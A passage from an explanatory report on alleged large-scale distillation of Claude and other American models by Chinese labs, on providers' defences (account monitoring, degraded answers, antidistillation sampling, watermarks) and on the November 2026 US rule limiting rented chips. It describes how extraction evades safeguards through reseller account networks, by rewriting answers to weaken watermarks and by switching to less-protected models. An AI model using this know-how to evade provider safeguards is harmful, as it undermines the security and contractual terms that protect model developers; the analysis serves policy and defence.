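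Anthropic's later counts were much higher. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*). The exchanges attributed to Alibaba came from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 43,000 per account, compared with about 670 per account in the February cases. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude.

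Better detection may explain part of the increase. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports export controls against them. But the US government made similar accusations. On 8 September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CNN reports that the agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development in the advisory.

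### What Chinese documents describe

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Its findings, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, show that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industrial use and that researchers often described it openly.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice was attractive because a team could keep a good answer from one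 expensive query and train on it many times.

The review doesn't show that Beijing ordered any of this. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, but they don't tell companies to distill American ones. Distillation is also legal and common elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a laboratory that uses them this way may be breaking a contract even where it breaks no law.

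The Shanghai project also shows that a team may need only 5,000 answers, which is within the normal use of a single business customer. Monitoring for accounts that make tens of thousands of requests can make bulk collection harder without preventing a team from improving one skill with a small, well-chosen set.

### Identity checks, monitoring and altered answers

The advisory recommends that companies verify more carefully who their customers are and watch for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that seem to coordinate their activity. Providers that share these signs with each other and with cloud companies can connect activity that looks harmless on any one service.

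These checks have the same weakness as the identity checks for sealed chips. A laboratory can use intermediaries, and closing one account doesn't identify the organisation behind it. Anthropic described one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Cutting off the whole network would also cut off some customers who only wanted to use Claude.

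If a provider suspects distillation but isn't sure, the agencies suggest making the answers less useful for training instead of closing the account. The provider can shorten the reasoning it shows, vary the style, or reach the same correct answer by different routes. It can also switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. If distillation is confirmed, the agencies say the provider can secretly alter the answers themselves.

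An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and not know why. A safety tester suspected by mistake might measure the weaker model and report the results as the stronger one's. The agencies therefore want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they make such changes. They also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, but stronger protection makes the answers less accurate for everybody.

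In March Anthropic began monitoring users for signs such as Chinese time zones without telling them, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. It withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it and others criticised it. Stricter identity checks also place a heavy burden on legitimate small users. Anthropic tightened them for education accounts and for its security research and start-up programmes, because fraudsters used these most often.

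### Answers that teach less, or that mark the student

Researchers have looked for ways to make answers less useful for training but still good for reading. In 2025 a group at Carnegie Mellon University proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how a model chooses its next token. In simplified form, it picks each token with a probability proportional to

p × exp(λΔ)

where p is the token's usual probability, Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets how strongly the provider acts on the estimate. Suppose the model would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52, so the model now slightly prefers the token that would teach a student less.

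The provider doesn't know which student the distiller is training, so it estimates Δ with a stand-in model, and the estimate may be poor if the real student is very different. Raising λ makes the answers less useful to a distiller but also pushes the model further from the tokens it ranks highest, causing more mistakes.

A watermark doesn't prevent distillation but can provide evidence of it. At each step, the provider's software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favours one. A reader won't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which the provider can test for with the key. In 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 from a suspect model is four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance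 about once in 30,000 tests.

Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that they could detect traces of a watermark in a student model even when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text carried the watermark, provided they had the student's weights. Chinese laboratories publish many of their weights, so providers could run this test on them. A match wouldn't prove a secret campaign, because a laboratory could have collected AI-written text that people had posted online. A distiller can also weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them.

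Evidence from a watermark would be useful only if somebody acted on it. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. As with the licences, those penalties would matter most to companies with foreign customers or suppliers.

### How much distillation explains

Chinese officials reject the accusation. The embassy in Washington called it a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said it was unfounded. Chinese regulators had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. They told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm promises. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry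 how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

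Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, sees Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence for the second view. The model came so close to the best American ones that copying their outputs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Chan points to the talent and resources going into Chinese AI. Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denied that it came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

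The amount of data partly supports Chan. At 1,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 151 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen3-235B. The company therefore still needed its own chips, data and engineers to build the model it trained on Claude's outputs. But good examples of hard tasks are far more useful for training than the same amount of web text, and they can improve the programming and reasoning skills that leaderboards measure.

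Distillation therefore probably helped Chinese laboratories finish their models faster, and helped most with the skills they could copy from good examples. It doesn't explain how they could train very large models.

### Open weights as a teacher

None of these defences applies to a model whose weights are public. A laboratory runs its own copy, so the owner can't check who is using the model, watch the requests or alter the answers. Antidistillation sampling and watermarks are usually part of the software that chooses the tokens, so the laboratory can leave them out. The owner could train a mark into the weights, but further training can erase it, as it did with many of OML's fingerprints. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan forbids distillation on paper, but Apache 2.0 doesn't.

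Open releases also limit what companies with closed models can gain by defending their outputs. If the best open model is as good as the best closed one was four months ago, a laboratory can reach that level by distilling the open model, without anyone's permission. Protecting the closed model denies the laboratory only the last four months of improvements. Those may be the ones it most wants, but the advantage lasts only until someone releases an equally good open model.

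The protection is also uneven across companies and models. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's best model, Fable, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to an older Claude model. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot had begun by November to distill models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. The defences at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed Moonshot down, but it could still distill other companies' models.

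### The November rule on rented chips

For several years, Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully, but many rented them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November. Its publication also ended the unused control on closed model weights.

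A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

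1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A data centre can give covered companies access to up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, without passing the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for the newer B300 at 223 chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites count as linked when a physical or digital network lets them work as a single pool. A laboratory that pooled chips across its rented sites might therefore make those sites count as one.

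The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. On its reading, suppliers needed a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing power. A centre that rented 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would be below the new limit, at 9.5 million TPP, but above the 50 per cent threshold. A centre that rented 800 of its 10,000 H100s to the company would be below that threshold but above the new limit. The bureau has told companies that broke the 2023 rule on this reading to report themselves, although many had understood such rentals to be lawful.

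### Checking owners and customers

The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A laboratory in Hangzhou could no longer avoid the limit by renting through its subsidiary in Singapore.

Chip suppliers must obtain records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about any prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The bureau wants evidence of who controls these customers partly to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs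 and restructurings.

The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre in Johor might know that its customer is Japanese but not who will receive the model. It would have to ask, and each extra step in the chain makes a false or incomplete answer harder to detect.

Data centres that already had the chips must comply too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau will decide each case individually. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use,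 unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States.

According to the National Law Review, the new control does not cover rentals inside the United States because those chips have never been exported. The bureau's authority over remote access is as uncertain here as it was for the June letters to Anthropic. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the bill to extend that authority, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre that lost Chinese customers might ask a court whether the bureau needed that bill to impose the control.

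The limit does not affect most other users, because few universities or start-ups rent 757 H100s, and those outside the listed countries can rent as many as they like. These customers may still have to prove who owns them, and data centres have to pay for the checks. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia will probably lose the most business. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four countries in the region.

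### The first reports of delay

On 26 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, that the two sets of measures were slowing Chinese laboratories (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

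According to the report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, and one person estimated that K4 might now arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, so it is more exposed to such a loss than laboratories with their own chips.

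The evidence of an effect is stronger for the distillation defences than for the chip rule. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule was one week old, so the rule can hardly have caused much of the delay. Data centres above the limit can keep serving Chinese customers until the February deadline. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't require. Moonshot could keep renting below the limit, its suppliers might get licences, and it was already looking for more capacity in Europe.

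Large models often finish late for ordinary reasons, and people close to a company may prefer to blame Washington. Still, the report is consistent with what is known about how these laboratories work. Chan told VOA that distillation defences work faster because they interfere with the later training that improves an existing model, while limits on rented chips mainly affect the pretraining of the next flagship model.

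Chinese chips could eventually reduce the effect. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba relied more on Nvidia chips abroad. He said 2027 would be the critical year for showing whether Chinese systems can run long training jobs reliably. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese laboratories harder to cut off later.

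### The computing needed to build on free weights

Limits on chips do much less to stop a team from building on a model that already exists. The next table shows how long several jobs would take on 757 H100s, the most that covered companies could use at one data centre without needing the new licence. It assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in total. The second row uses the 151 billion tokens of answers estimated above.

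| Job | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on 100 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 44 seconds |
| Training it on 151 billion tokens of another model's answers | 2.0 × 10²² | 18 hours |
| Continued pretraining on 500 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²² | 2.5 days |
| Training Qwen3-235B from scratch | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| Training a model as large as China's biggest known run | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |

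These are minimum times for a single successful run. Teams also need computing power for failed experiments and for preparing data. Reinforcement learning can take far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. Even if this multiplied the computation needed for continued pretraining by ten, the job would take less than a month.

The rule therefore puts the most pressure on laboratories that want to train a new flagship, the ones it is meant to hold back. A laboratory that can't train one can still improve the strongest weights available. On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. A laboratory without a good existing model could start from Kimi K3, or from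 an American model if a company released a better one. The less computing power Chinese laboratories have for pretraining, the more such a release would help them.
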